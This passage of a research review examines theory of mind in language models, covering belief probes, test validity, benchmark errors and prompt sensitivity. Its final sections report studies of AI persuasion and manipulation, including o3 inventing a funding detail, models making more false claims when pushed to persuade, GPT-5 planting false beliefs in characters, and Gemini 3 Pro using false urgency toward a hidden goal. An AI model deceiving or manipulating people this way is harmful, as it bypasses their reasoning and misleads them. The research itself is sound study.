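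Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems with sharing or using knowledge. For example, one agent twice asked a teammate to put a bowl in a kitchen that the teammate wasn't allowed to enter. The benchmark dates from May 2026, and the models tested on it are older than the GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 models that You and colleagues tested on nested beliefs in October.

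### Reading beliefs from a model's activity

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Zhu, Zhang and Wang did this in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) using probes, small programs that learn to predict some fact from these numbers. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained some probes to predict whether the statement was true and others to predict whether Noor would think it was.

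Each probe used the activity of one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. It computed

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the head's activity, w and b are values learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability. In Mistral-7B, a small model, many heads revealed whether the statement was true. Most revealed nothing about Noor's belief, but for a group of heads in the middle layers the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time.

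A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A model's internal activity contains a great deal of information about the story, and a probe trained on the right answers may find a pattern in it that has no effect on what the model writes.

### Changing beliefs in a model's activity

Researchers can test whether a pattern matters by changing it and seeing whether the model's answers change. Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity of selected heads while Mistral-7B answered questions about what characters believed. The table gives the share of correct answers. The last column gives the share of stories for which the model was right both when the character saw the change in the story and when they missed it.

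| Change to the activity | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The third row illustrates the courier's problem. A probe could read the character's belief from this pattern, but strengthening the pattern didn't improve the answers. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a stronger signal about what was really true overrode it. Strengthening the pattern in the last row, which contrasts the belief with reality, doubled the score on false beliefs.

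The results were less encouraging for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, where the same kind of change raised the false-belief score from 0.47 to 0.74 but lowered the true-belief score from 0.73 to 0.63. The share of stories with both answers right rose only from 0.37 to 0.38. The change may simply have made this model more likely to answer as if characters are mistaken, as the word "thinks" does.

More precise interventions can show how a model finds its answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied Llama 3 70B and two other models. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". The researchers thought that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story. It would then use the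 labels for Carla and her container to find the label "second drink", and use that label to look up the word "coffee".

To test this, they ran the model on a second story, where the right answer was the first drink, tea. They copied part of the model's activity from that story into the story about beer and coffee. If the copied activity contained the word itself, the answer should become "tea". If it contained only the label "first drink", the answer should become "beer", which was the right answer in neither story. The model answered "beer" when they copied activity from the middle layers and "tea" when they copied it from later layers. A probe couldn't have shown this, and the result is hard to explain if the model only remembered how stories about mistaken characters go.

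Much of this procedure would work just as well for keeping track of who owns which car. The part most specific to belief concerns what characters can see. If the story says that one character can observe the other, the model does another lookup to retrieve what the observed character did. Prakash and colleagues took the model's activity for a sentence saying that a character couldn't see the other and replaced it with the activity for a sentence saying that she could. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. But their stories stated outright who could see whom, and they studied only stories that the model had answered correctly.

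*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* adds that models may not store beliefs separately from facts. Suppose a model is given a story in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. Changing a small part of the model's activity can make it answer that Anna thinks the cup is red. But changes to this part affected answers about the real colour about as strongly, so this part seems to store a colour without marking it as a belief. Another part, active when the question comes, selects whether the model reports Anna's belief or reality. The model used much the same colour store when it had to infer Anna's belief from what she had seen, instead of being told what she believed.

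Successful interventions can still mislead, because researchers search for a part of the activity that changes the answer when altered, and they may find one that the model doesn't normally use. The team therefore also removed the selecting part while the model processed unaltered text, and the results indicated that the model normally uses it. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside models, reports a similar check. The system identified attention heads in Pythia-1B involved in distinguishing facts from beliefs, and switching them off confirmed their role. These heads probably handle beliefs stated in the text, since even the larger Pythia models couldn't infer beliefs in Rivière and colleagues' stories.

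A causal model must also connect beliefs with actions, and most of these experiments only asked what characters believed. Zhu and colleagues applied the contrasting pattern they had found with belief questions while Mistral-7B predicted what characters would do. Its score rose from 0.30 to 0.40 for mistaken characters and fell only from 0.92 to 0.90 for characters who weren't mistaken. The effect is small, but it suggests that the model's answers about beliefs and actions partly depend on the same activity. A stronger test would let the model act. Researchers could alter its activity so that it represents Noor as mistaken about the milk, then see whether it warns her.

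## How far the fiction studies bear on language models

The dispute over fiction suggests an argument about language models:

1. Researchers who claimed that fiction improves theory of mind relied on tests whose scores have an uncertain meaning.
2. Researchers who claim that language models have theory of mind rely on similar tests.
3. If the meaning of a test is uncertain, a high score supports only a modest conclusion, whoever takes it.

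So a model's high score would show only something modest, such as that it answers questions of this kind well.

### Failed replications and faulty tests

One could object that the fiction research failed because reading a literary story has no benefit, not because of a flaw in the Eyes Test. If patients on a new drug stay as feverish as patients without it, doctors conclude that the drug doesn't work and continue to trust the thermometer. On this view, psychologists learned nothing about the Eyes Test when large replications found no benefit from a literary story, so the failures have no bearing on what a model's score means.

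The failed replications have three possible explanations, which predict different results.

| Explanation | Prediction | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| One story has little or no effect | The benefit disappears in large samples, but scores still vary with other traits | Scores rose with knowledge of authors, but mostly not after a literary story |
| The test is too noisy | Scores vary with hardly anything | Scores varied with knowledge of authors and with vocabulary |
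| The test measures another ability | Scores follow that ability most closely, whether or not stories help | Scores followed vocabulary more closely than emotion recognition |

Random error in the test is the least likely explanation. It multiplies a difference between groups, measured in standard deviations, by the square root of the test's reliability. At the reliability of 0.68 that van Kuijk and colleagues found, a real difference would look about 18 percent smaller. But Kidd and Castano used the same test, so random error presumably shrank their result too.

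The findings fit both of the other explanations. A single story probably has little effect, and the Eyes Test probably measures something other than theory of mind. The objection is right about the replications, but the evidence that the test's meaning is uncertain comes from validation studies, and it would be just as strong if every replication had succeeded. With models, the high scores are often easy to reproduce, and the disagreement among researchers is mostly about what they mean.

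### The Eyes Test given to models

Some researchers have given models the Eyes Test itself. Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024), in *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, did so soon after ChatGPT began to accept images in September 2023. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, later gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each of two versions 100 times and compared its scores with those of thousands of people. The second version, the Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, has 37 new colour photographs of more diverse people and uses easier words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would average 25%.

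| Model | Test | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | Eyes Test | 28 and 33 (two runs) | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4 | Eyes Test | 72 and 75 (two runs) | 73 |
| GPT-4o | Eyes Test | 90 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | Multiracial version | 83 | 62 |

GPT-4o could have memorised the answers to the original test, which thousands of papers cite. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) therefore also used the multiracial version, which appeared online in April 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The model outperformed people on both versions.

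The figures from Akben and colleagues also count against memorisation. If GPT-4o had memorised the old test's answers, its lead should have been larger on that test, but it led by 19 points there and by 21 on the new one. The figures also suggest that the lead doesn't come mainly from knowing difficult words, because the new test's easier words didn't reduce it. Neither conclusion is certain, because the two tests use different photographs and were taken by different people. The new test had also been online for about ten months when Akben and colleagues ran their study.

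Strachan and colleagues found that turning the photographs upside down reduced people's accuracy on the original test by about 15 percent and GPT-4o's by more than 50 percent. On the multiracial version, GPT-4o scored below chance when the photographs were upside down, which is possible only if it consistently selects wrong answers. For example, it repeatedly labelled "threatening" eyes as "scared", the mistake that people were least likely to make.

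This suggests that GPT-4o processes faces differently from people, but it is weak evidence about theory of mind, because OpenAI warns that its models have trouble with rotated images, and a model that can't make out a face can't identify the emotion it shows. The model also did better with white faces than with others, whereas people showed no significant difference.

Akben and colleagues also had groups vote on each answer. By their estimate, groups of people answered 99.8 percent of the Eyes Test correctly, compared with 95.9 percent for groups of GPT-4o runs. They credit the wisdom of crowds. But the "correct" answers on the Eyes Test are the ones most people chose in a trial, so a large group that votes should nearly always pick them. On the multiracial version, whose creators had an independent basis for the answers, people's advantage was smaller, 96.0 percent to 92.4 percent.

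These results show that GPT-4o was good at matching words to upright eyes. Strachan and colleagues asked it "What emotion do the eyes in the image show?", which is a question about emotion recognition. If the Eyes Test is a doubtful measure of theory of mind in people, a higher score from a model doesn't make the test a better measure.

### Where the two cases differ

Most tests for models use written stories, so the criticisms of the Eyes Test don't automatically apply to them. Wang and colleagues observe that most of the tests psychologists consider invalid involve pictures or other material besides text, and advise caution about giving visual tests to models. There is a stronger case that false-belief stories measure theory of mind in people, since it is hard to answer them correctly without considering what the character believes. The main doubt is whether models answer them in some other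 way. So the two fields rely on similar tests only in part.

The fiction experiments also compared group averages, which cancels out many faults in a test. If difficult words lower everyone's score by two points, both averages fall by two and the difference between them stays the same. The same fault would distort a claim about level of ability, such as the claim that a model reads eyes as well as people do, because people would lose two points and a model that knows the words would lose none. In this respect, claims about models need a better test than the fiction experiments did.

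Van Kuijk and colleagues considered a reliability of 0.68 sufficient for comparing group averages, in which random errors nearly cancel. Repeated runs similarly reduce random error in a model's average, but they don't remove the model's consistent mistakes. In the study by Elyoseph and colleagues, ChatGPT-4's two runs differed on only 2 of the 36 items, and most of its mistakes were the same both times. A hundred runs can therefore give a very precise average without showing what the test measures.

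Because models are easy to retest, researchers can still use controls that would be impractical with people. *CogToM* (2026), a theory of mind benchmark, puts every question to a model five times with the answer options in different orders, so that a preference for option A can't raise the score. This would be hard to do with a person, who would remember the question. However, while psychologists can recruit new people from the same population years later, a company can change or withdraw a model. For this reason, Strachan and colleagues included Meta's downloadable LLaMA2 models in their text tests, alongside GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

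Human norms are hard to apply to models because they are meant for human test-takers. In a person, a score below 22 on the Eyes Test counts as a sign of significant impairment. Bard scored 10 and 12, but it would make no sense to diagnose it with an impairment. We might expect a person who scores 32 to notice when a friend is upset, because such skills probably go together in people, but we can't assume they do in a model.

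The choice of comparison group matters too. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81 percent on five such tests, compared with 56 percent for people. The human figure came from the tests' original validation studies, so people and models may have taken them under different conditions. Testing people alongside the models, as Strachan and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

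### What carries over

In both fields, "theory of mind" refers to many different abilities. Wang and colleagues cite a review that divides it into 39. Fiction researchers used both the Eyes Test and the Yoni task to measure it, although scores on the two correlate only weakly. In tests of language models, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories but worse on faux pas. LLaMA2-70B was the weakest model on the other tests, yet it did better than people on faux pas. Ranking the two models by faux pas alone would therefore reverse their order on most of the other tests.

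Research on fiction and research on language models have each often relied on a single kind of test. Most of the fiction experiments used the Eyes Test, and Kosinski based his claims about models on false-belief stories. Verbal skill complicates both kinds of test. A large vocabulary helps people on the Eyes Test, and a model's command of language may help it with written stories. However, small models that understood stories fairly well still failed questions about false beliefs.

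In both fields, results can also depend on researchers' choices about procedure and analysis. In van Kuijk and colleagues' data, the literary readers' advantage of about 1.5 points disappeared under a stricter rule about reading times. In tests of models, researchers have to decide which runs to exclude. In their study of the Eyes Test, Strachan and colleagues discarded and repeated a few runs in which GPT-4o gave no usable answers, for example because it responded that it couldn't identify an emotion from the eyes alone. The rule is reasonable, but the resulting score covers only runs in which GPT-4o gave usable answers.

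### Rewording the faux pas question

The wording of a question can matter much more than a few excluded runs. In the faux pas story about Jill's new curtains, Strachan and colleagues first asked whether the speaker, Lisa, knew that the curtains were new. GPT-4 often answered questions like this by saying that it couldn't tell from the story, which counts as wrong, and it scored below people. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 claimed that the speaker had known in only 2 of 349 responses.

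When the researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly for every story. They concluded that it had been able to make the inference earlier but was too cautious to commit to an answer. Further variations suggested that LLaMA2-70B's success was misleading, because it may simply have tended to answer that people didn't know things.

Both wordings are defensible, as were both reading-time rules. The original is the wording used to test people. The new one asks more directly for the inference, but it also makes clear that a best guess is enough. A researcher who used only the original would have reported that GPT-4 was worse than people at understanding faux pas, and one who used only the new wording would have reported a perfect score.

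### Removing faulty items

Scores also depend on which items researchers keep. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025), in *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, reviewed every item in three benchmarks of social reasoning. In ToMi, the benchmark of computer-generated false-belief stories, they checked 600 questions about 100 stories and found that 50 of the official answers contradicted the story. They then tested five models on the original stories and on a cleaned set. In a third condition, they also let the models see the earlier questions about each story, as a person taking the test would. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

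| Model | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned, earlier questions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 47 | 69 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67 | 73 | 84 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 68 | 81 | 79 |
| GPT-4 | 70 | 85 | 82 |
| o1 | 76 | 86 | 91 |

Cleaning raised GPT-4's score by 15 points and increased its lead over GPT-3.5 from 3 points to 12. When the models could see the earlier questions, GPT-3.5 was 2 points ahead. So which model seems better at reasoning about beliefs depends on whether they can see the earlier questions, which a reader might never notice from a published score.

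Correcting a wrong answer key differs from choosing a reading-time rule, because only one of the two keys is right. But many of the faults that Mousavi and colleagues found were less clear-cut, such as ambiguous wording. They also took it as a sign of a faulty item when an answer that seemed reasonable was marked wrong. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it can favour models, because it draws more attention to items they fail than to items they pass by luck.

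Removing faulty items from a benchmark can move a model from below the human score to above it. On SocialIQa, a benchmark of everyday social situations, GPT-4 rose from 81 to 90 percent after researchers removed such items. The published human score is 87 percent, but people were tested on the full set and might also have done better on the cleaned one.

A narrower selection can have the opposite effect. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, GPT-3.5 got at least 70 percent of the ToMi questions right overall but only 46 percent of those about false beliefs. Kim and colleagues later found that o3-mini did badly on true beliefs. They had also found errors in their benchmarks, but de Haan and colleagues say the reported results come from a corrected version, so faulty items probably explain less of o3-mini's low scores than they otherwise might.

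Marking rules cause errors too. ToMi's standard scoring accepts only answers that match the official words. Mousavi and colleagues found that about 30 percent of the answers marked wrong were correct but less specific, for example naming the right room instead of the container in it.

### Reading a model's answer

Recent work on facial emotion shows how much the method of reading a model's answer can matter. EmoNet-Face-HQ is a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts rated for 40 emotions. Its creators concluded that general-purpose models were on average no better than random guessing. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) noticed that one of the benchmark's prompts required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that saw only three had to list 22 others it did not see.

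The analysis focused on the five emotions on which the experts agreed most, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with the prompt that required 25 emotions and 0.432 with one that didn't. Agreement between two experts was 0.468.

Hallmen and colleagues then tested 11 downloadable models in two ways. When each model wrote out its ratings, the average agreement with an expert was 0.425, slightly less than between two experts. When the researchers asked about one emotion at a time and recorded the probability that the model gave to "yes", the average agreement was 0.553, more than between two experts. About half of the improvement came from asking separate questions, and the rest from using probabilities.

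The new method may not be fairer, since the experts gave ratings rather than probabilities. The improvement was also small and inconsistent on real photographs of posed expressions. Still, a researcher who saw only the original benchmark would have concluded that the models couldn't do the task.

### Sensitivity to wording

Models' answers to psychological tests often depend on wording. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cites a study in which trivial changes, such as new labels for the options, could change more than 70 percent of models' answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models that were playing invented characters. For many questions, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning affected the answers more than changing the character did.

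However, Street and colleagues report in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that changes to the prompt did not affect GPT-4 or Google's Flan-PaLM. Researchers therefore have to measure prompt sensitivity for each model and test.

They can do so by running the same items under many reasonable wordings. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) supports this approach, although it concerns a different measurement, whether a model's internal activity shows that it recognises a test. In that study, the wording determined whether larger models seemed to recognise tests more or less than smaller ones. Since different wordings ranked the models differently, adding test items couldn't solve the problem, but averaging over wordings could.

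A researcher could, for example, put the faux pas question to a fresh copy of a model in 20 wordings, score the answers under several rules and publish the full range of scores. If the model does better than people under nearly all the wordings and rules, its success doesn't depend on one researcher's choices, though it could still come from something other than theory of mind.

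## Theory of mind and the ability to manipulate people

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason instead of appealing to it. Suppose a phone company uses a chatbot to sell an expensive plan. The chatbot persuades a customer rationally if it points out that she often exceeds her data limit. It manipulates her if it falsely tells her the offer ends in ten minutes. Deception, deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Coercion is different because it takes options away instead of influencing how someone chooses between them.

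Many people worry that theory of mind would make a model better at manipulating people, much as a swindler can exploit a widow more easily if he knows she is lonely. By this argument, rising scores on theory of mind tests are a warning sign.

The argument assumes that manipulators succeed by working out what each victim believes and wants. But a fake deadline works on many customers, even if the seller knows nothing about them. If the assumption is right, persuaders should do much better when they know their target's beliefs and wants, and those who are bad at working these out should rarely succeed.

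### A persuasion game

Someone who can predict that Sally will look in the basket may not know how to make her look in the box. That takes planning theory of mind, the ability to use a causal model of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with a game called MindGames.

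In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example about AI policy. Each proposal increases, decreases or doesn't affect each of three things: the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five.

In one game, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target likes safety, speed and trust, and at first prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A will speed up development and that C will reduce safety. But if the persuader also reveals that B will increase both speed and trust, the target will choose B. The table gives each proposal a point for every known effect that the target likes and subtracts one for every known effect that it dislikes. (The starting scores are invented.)

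| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five effects, at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A increases speed and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine effects | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader therefore can't win by revealing everything. Praising A alone isn't enough either, because A and C would then tie at 1 and the target would stay with C.

Revealing facts at random rarely works. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two ruin the plan and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the probability of winning is:

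P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts. The bracket is the probability that both necessary facts then come up among the other seven. It subtracts the probability of missing each one, then adds back the probability of missing both, which the subtraction counts twice. P is highest, at about 7.5 percent, when n is six.

Moore and colleagues ran three experiments comparing OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others the persuader had to ask. In the first experiment, the target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and always chose the proposal with the highest score, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second, the targets were people who had to choose according to values the researchers assigned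 to them. In the third, people chose according to their own values, which they had reported in a survey. The table shows the percentage of games each persuader won.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | People | Number of games (o3, people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6 | 29 | About 200 each |
| Bot | Revealed | 65 | 22 | About 200 each |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51 | 34 | 43, 44 |
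| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66 | 35 | 35, 62 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43 | 37 | 23, 57 |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94 | 54 | 18, 48 |

When the bot's values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. It asked an average of 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. Revealing more facts made o3 more likely to push the bot towards the wrong proposal.

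The same approach worked against people. When the targets' assigned values were hidden, o3 won about half its games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the values were revealed.

### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation in the second experiment. When values were hidden, o3 and the human persuaders would each have won 2 percent of their games against the bot. Their actual wins therefore rarely came from revealing just the right facts.

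Part of the difference arises because the bot kept its earlier choice when two proposals scored the same, whereas a person could switch to the persuader's favourite without being worse off. Human targets made the same choice as the bot in 61 percent of games, an equally good one in 20 percent and a better one in 19 percent. In the example above, A is better for the target than C, so a target who moves to A gains even if the persuader gave a poor reason. But the targets seldom found the best proposal. They could earn a dollar each time they did, and their bonuses averaged nine cents.

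The low number of questions doesn't prove that o3 ignored what people thought, because people also volunteer information. In one conversation about ocean energy, a target mentioned that the health of the oceans mattered most, and o3 then rebuilt its case for proposal B around reefs and acidification. o3 already had the target's survey answers in that game, but the example shows that a persuader can adapt to someone without asking questions.

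In another game, o3 told a target that 2 percent of a project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. It must have invented this detail, because the game specified only whether each proposal would increase, decrease or not affect each attribute. Misrepresenting facts in this way counts as manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, and o3 didn't need to know anything about the target to do it.

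Human persuaders changed their approach too. When the target's values were hidden, they asked the bot an average of 6.1 questions per game, but asked people with assigned values 1.6 and people with their own values 1.3. They could use planning theory of mind when nothing else worked, but seem to have relied on it much less when persuading other people. Moore and colleagues suggest that it takes too much effort, or that ordinary persuasion doesn't require it. They also suspect that it matters more with listeners who think carefully about what they hear, but the experiments didn't test this.

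### How reliable the results are

The experiments with human targets are small, partly because the researchers excluded many games. They kept 184 of 413 games in the second experiment and 146 of 422 in the third. In most of the excluded games, the target's first choice didn't fit the assigned or reported values. In the third experiment, the researchers excluded three-quarters of o3's games for this reason, but only half of the human persuaders' games. The targets made this choice before receiving any messages, so o3 can't have influenced it. The two groups of targets may have differed from the start, which weakens the comparison between o3 and people.

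The 94 percent figure comes from 17 wins in 18 games. When the researchers put the excluded games back, o3 no longer did significantly better with revealed values than with hidden ones in the third experiment. Its lead over human persuaders with revealed values was significant with or without those games, although without them it narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051).

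o3's failure against the bot rests on many more games, but it has several possible explanations. Moore and colleagues think o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive tactics and lacks a causal model of the target's mind. They acknowledge that weak planning could produce the same result. With the bot's values revealed, o3 was nearly three times as successful as people at choosing what to say. So its main problem may have been that it didn't gather the information it needed.

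An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. It tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, in variants of the hidden game. The model won 20 percent of games normally, 60 percent after seeing an example of a successful game, and 80 percent when it had to choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact. A hint that it might want to ask questions didn't help. Each variant had only 20 games, so these figures are rough, but the improvement is large.

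Moore and colleagues reply that knowing to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, and the successful variants partly supply that knowledge. This is a fair point about what o1-preview could do on its own, but it is less reassuring about safety, because someone who wanted to manipulate people could give the model the same instructions.

The bot may have put o3 at a disadvantage. People in conversation usually offer relevant information, and language models learned mostly from such conversations, but the bot said nothing about its values unless asked. It also relied on another model, GPT-4o, to recognise when a persuader had asked a question or revealed a fact. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater thought revealed something. Both kinds of persuader probably lost some games because of such errors.

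### Producing beliefs through action

Newer models do well at a different planning task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne test. The model has to give Sally a belief, rather than read a story and answer a question about what she believes. It could give her a false belief by sending her out of the room and then moving her marble.

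The models could move objects, change their properties and direct characters in and out of rooms. One simple goal was to make Liam believe that Ava was in the break room. Harder tasks combined up to three goals, some of which involved beliefs about beliefs. The 600 tasks had settings such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people each did 15 tasks, after passing two simple ones to show they could use the interface.

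The researchers also wrote a version of each task in which the model answered questions about a story where the same goal had been reached. The table covers the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Answered every question correctly | Produced the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 | 36 |
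| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 80 |

People scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on questions but produced the right beliefs in only a third of the tasks. A conventional test would therefore have overestimated how well most of these models could act on what they knew about beliefs. GPT-5 was about as good at producing beliefs as at answering questions, and it completed 74 tasks for which it had answered a question incorrectly.

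All the models and the human participants were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which Slater and colleagues consider encouraging for safety. But this may only be because false beliefs take more planning, since the model has to keep a character from seeing something. If so, a model that plans better should also be better at deception, and the gap between true and false beliefs was already much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other strong models.

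The task is still far from real manipulation, because the characters go wherever the model sends them and never become suspicious. The model also controls what they see, so it doesn't have to discover what a stranger already believes or wants. In this respect, the task resembles MindGames with the target's values revealed, where o3 also did well. The task also doesn't show whether a model would deceive anyone without being told to.

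### Personal data

A persuader doesn't have to infer what a person thinks if someone else supplies that information. A company, for example, might give a chatbot a customer's age, politics and past purchases. If theory of mind matters because it lets a persuader fit the message to the person, such data should help too.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues tested persuasion in online debates, in which people argued against either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received demographic information that the participant had given in a survey. The preprint *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) describes 560 debates with 820 people on 30 topics.

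The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), reports that participants had 81 percent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal data about them than when it was a person without that data. GPT-4 without the data had no significant advantage over people. Human debaters did not do significantly better when they had the data.

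These results don't establish that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a significant difference (p = 0.04), but explained in an *Author Correction* (2026) that this was a calculation error. The data raised the odds by an estimated 49 percent, but the confidence interval runs from a 3 percent decrease to a 128 percent increase (p = 0.07), so the true benefit could be large or close to zero.

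A much larger study found a small benefit from personalisation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers personalised some conversations by giving the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, or by training it with these and nine facts such as age and party. The table compares personalisation with other ways of making models more persuasive. Gains are in points on the 100-point scale, and the last column gives the approximate effect of a conversation without the change.

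| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Choosing replies that a second model predicts will persuade (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different training | 3.5 | 8.6 |

Personalisation increased the effect by about 5 percent, and no method of personalising added more than one point. Most of the other changes increased the effect several times as much. But choosing the most persuasive replies added only 0.6 points for commercial models, possibly because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

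However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Matz and colleagues in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones. The studies used different kinds of data and measured different outcomes, so the effect of personalisation may depend on what the persuader knows and what it is trying to achieve.

### Facts, invented facts and conversation

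The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the experiment. Two other strategies depend more on the listener. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing invites people to discuss their experiences without judging them. Both worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The models may have carried out these strategies badly, so understanding the listener could still be useful.

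When the models made more claims, more of them were also false. When GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. But the inaccuracies don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a Llama model to invent information made its claims less accurate without making it significantly more persuasive. A persuader can make false claims without knowing anything about the people it misleads.

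Inferring mental states may still be important despite the small benefit of personalisation, because participants in every conversation could reveal their opinions as they talked. A model without personal data could still respond to their objections. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. This advantage could come from answering people's objections or from the extra information that fits into a longer conversation. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a normal conversation with one in which the model delivers the same amount of information without receiving the person's replies.

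For political opinions, the greater danger seems to come from training models to persuade and having them produce many claims. Personal data adds little, and it is unknown how much inferring mental states contributes. Fraud and blackmail could be different, because success may depend on one fact about one victim. In MindGames, when success depended on the bot's particular values, revealing them raised o3's success rate from 6 to 65 percent.

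### Human manipulators and persuasive children

The meta-analyses of psychopathy described earlier found deficits in cognitive empathy too. They therefore don't support the idea that theory of mind is what makes someone a good manipulator, which would predict that people who habitually exploit others are unusually good at reading minds. But those studies measured empathy rather than success at manipulation, so the most successful manipulators could still have this ability.

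Research on children gives better evidence that theory of mind can help with persuasion. Moore and colleagues cite studies in which children had to choose an argument that fit a listener's beliefs or preferences. For instance, a child who wants a dog might have to persuade a parent who thinks dogs bite, so the child should argue that this dog is gentle, not that it is quiet. A child who ignores the parent's belief has no reason to prefer one argument to the other.

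Psychologists use such tasks to test theory of mind, but they design them to count only a fitting argument as correct, much as the rational bot in MindGames responded only to the right facts. The tasks show that children can use theory of mind to persuade someone, not that they need it in everyday life, where a parent might give in because the child keeps asking.

### How developers and regulators assess manipulation

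Google DeepMind measures both a model's use of manipulative tactics and its effect on people. Akbulut and colleagues at the company tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked to the model or read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, they gave their opinion again and made decisions such as whether to invest part of their bonus.

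The model always had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to choose the riskier fund. In one version, the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics. The eight tactics they counted included false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. In the conversations about policy, the model used at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal.

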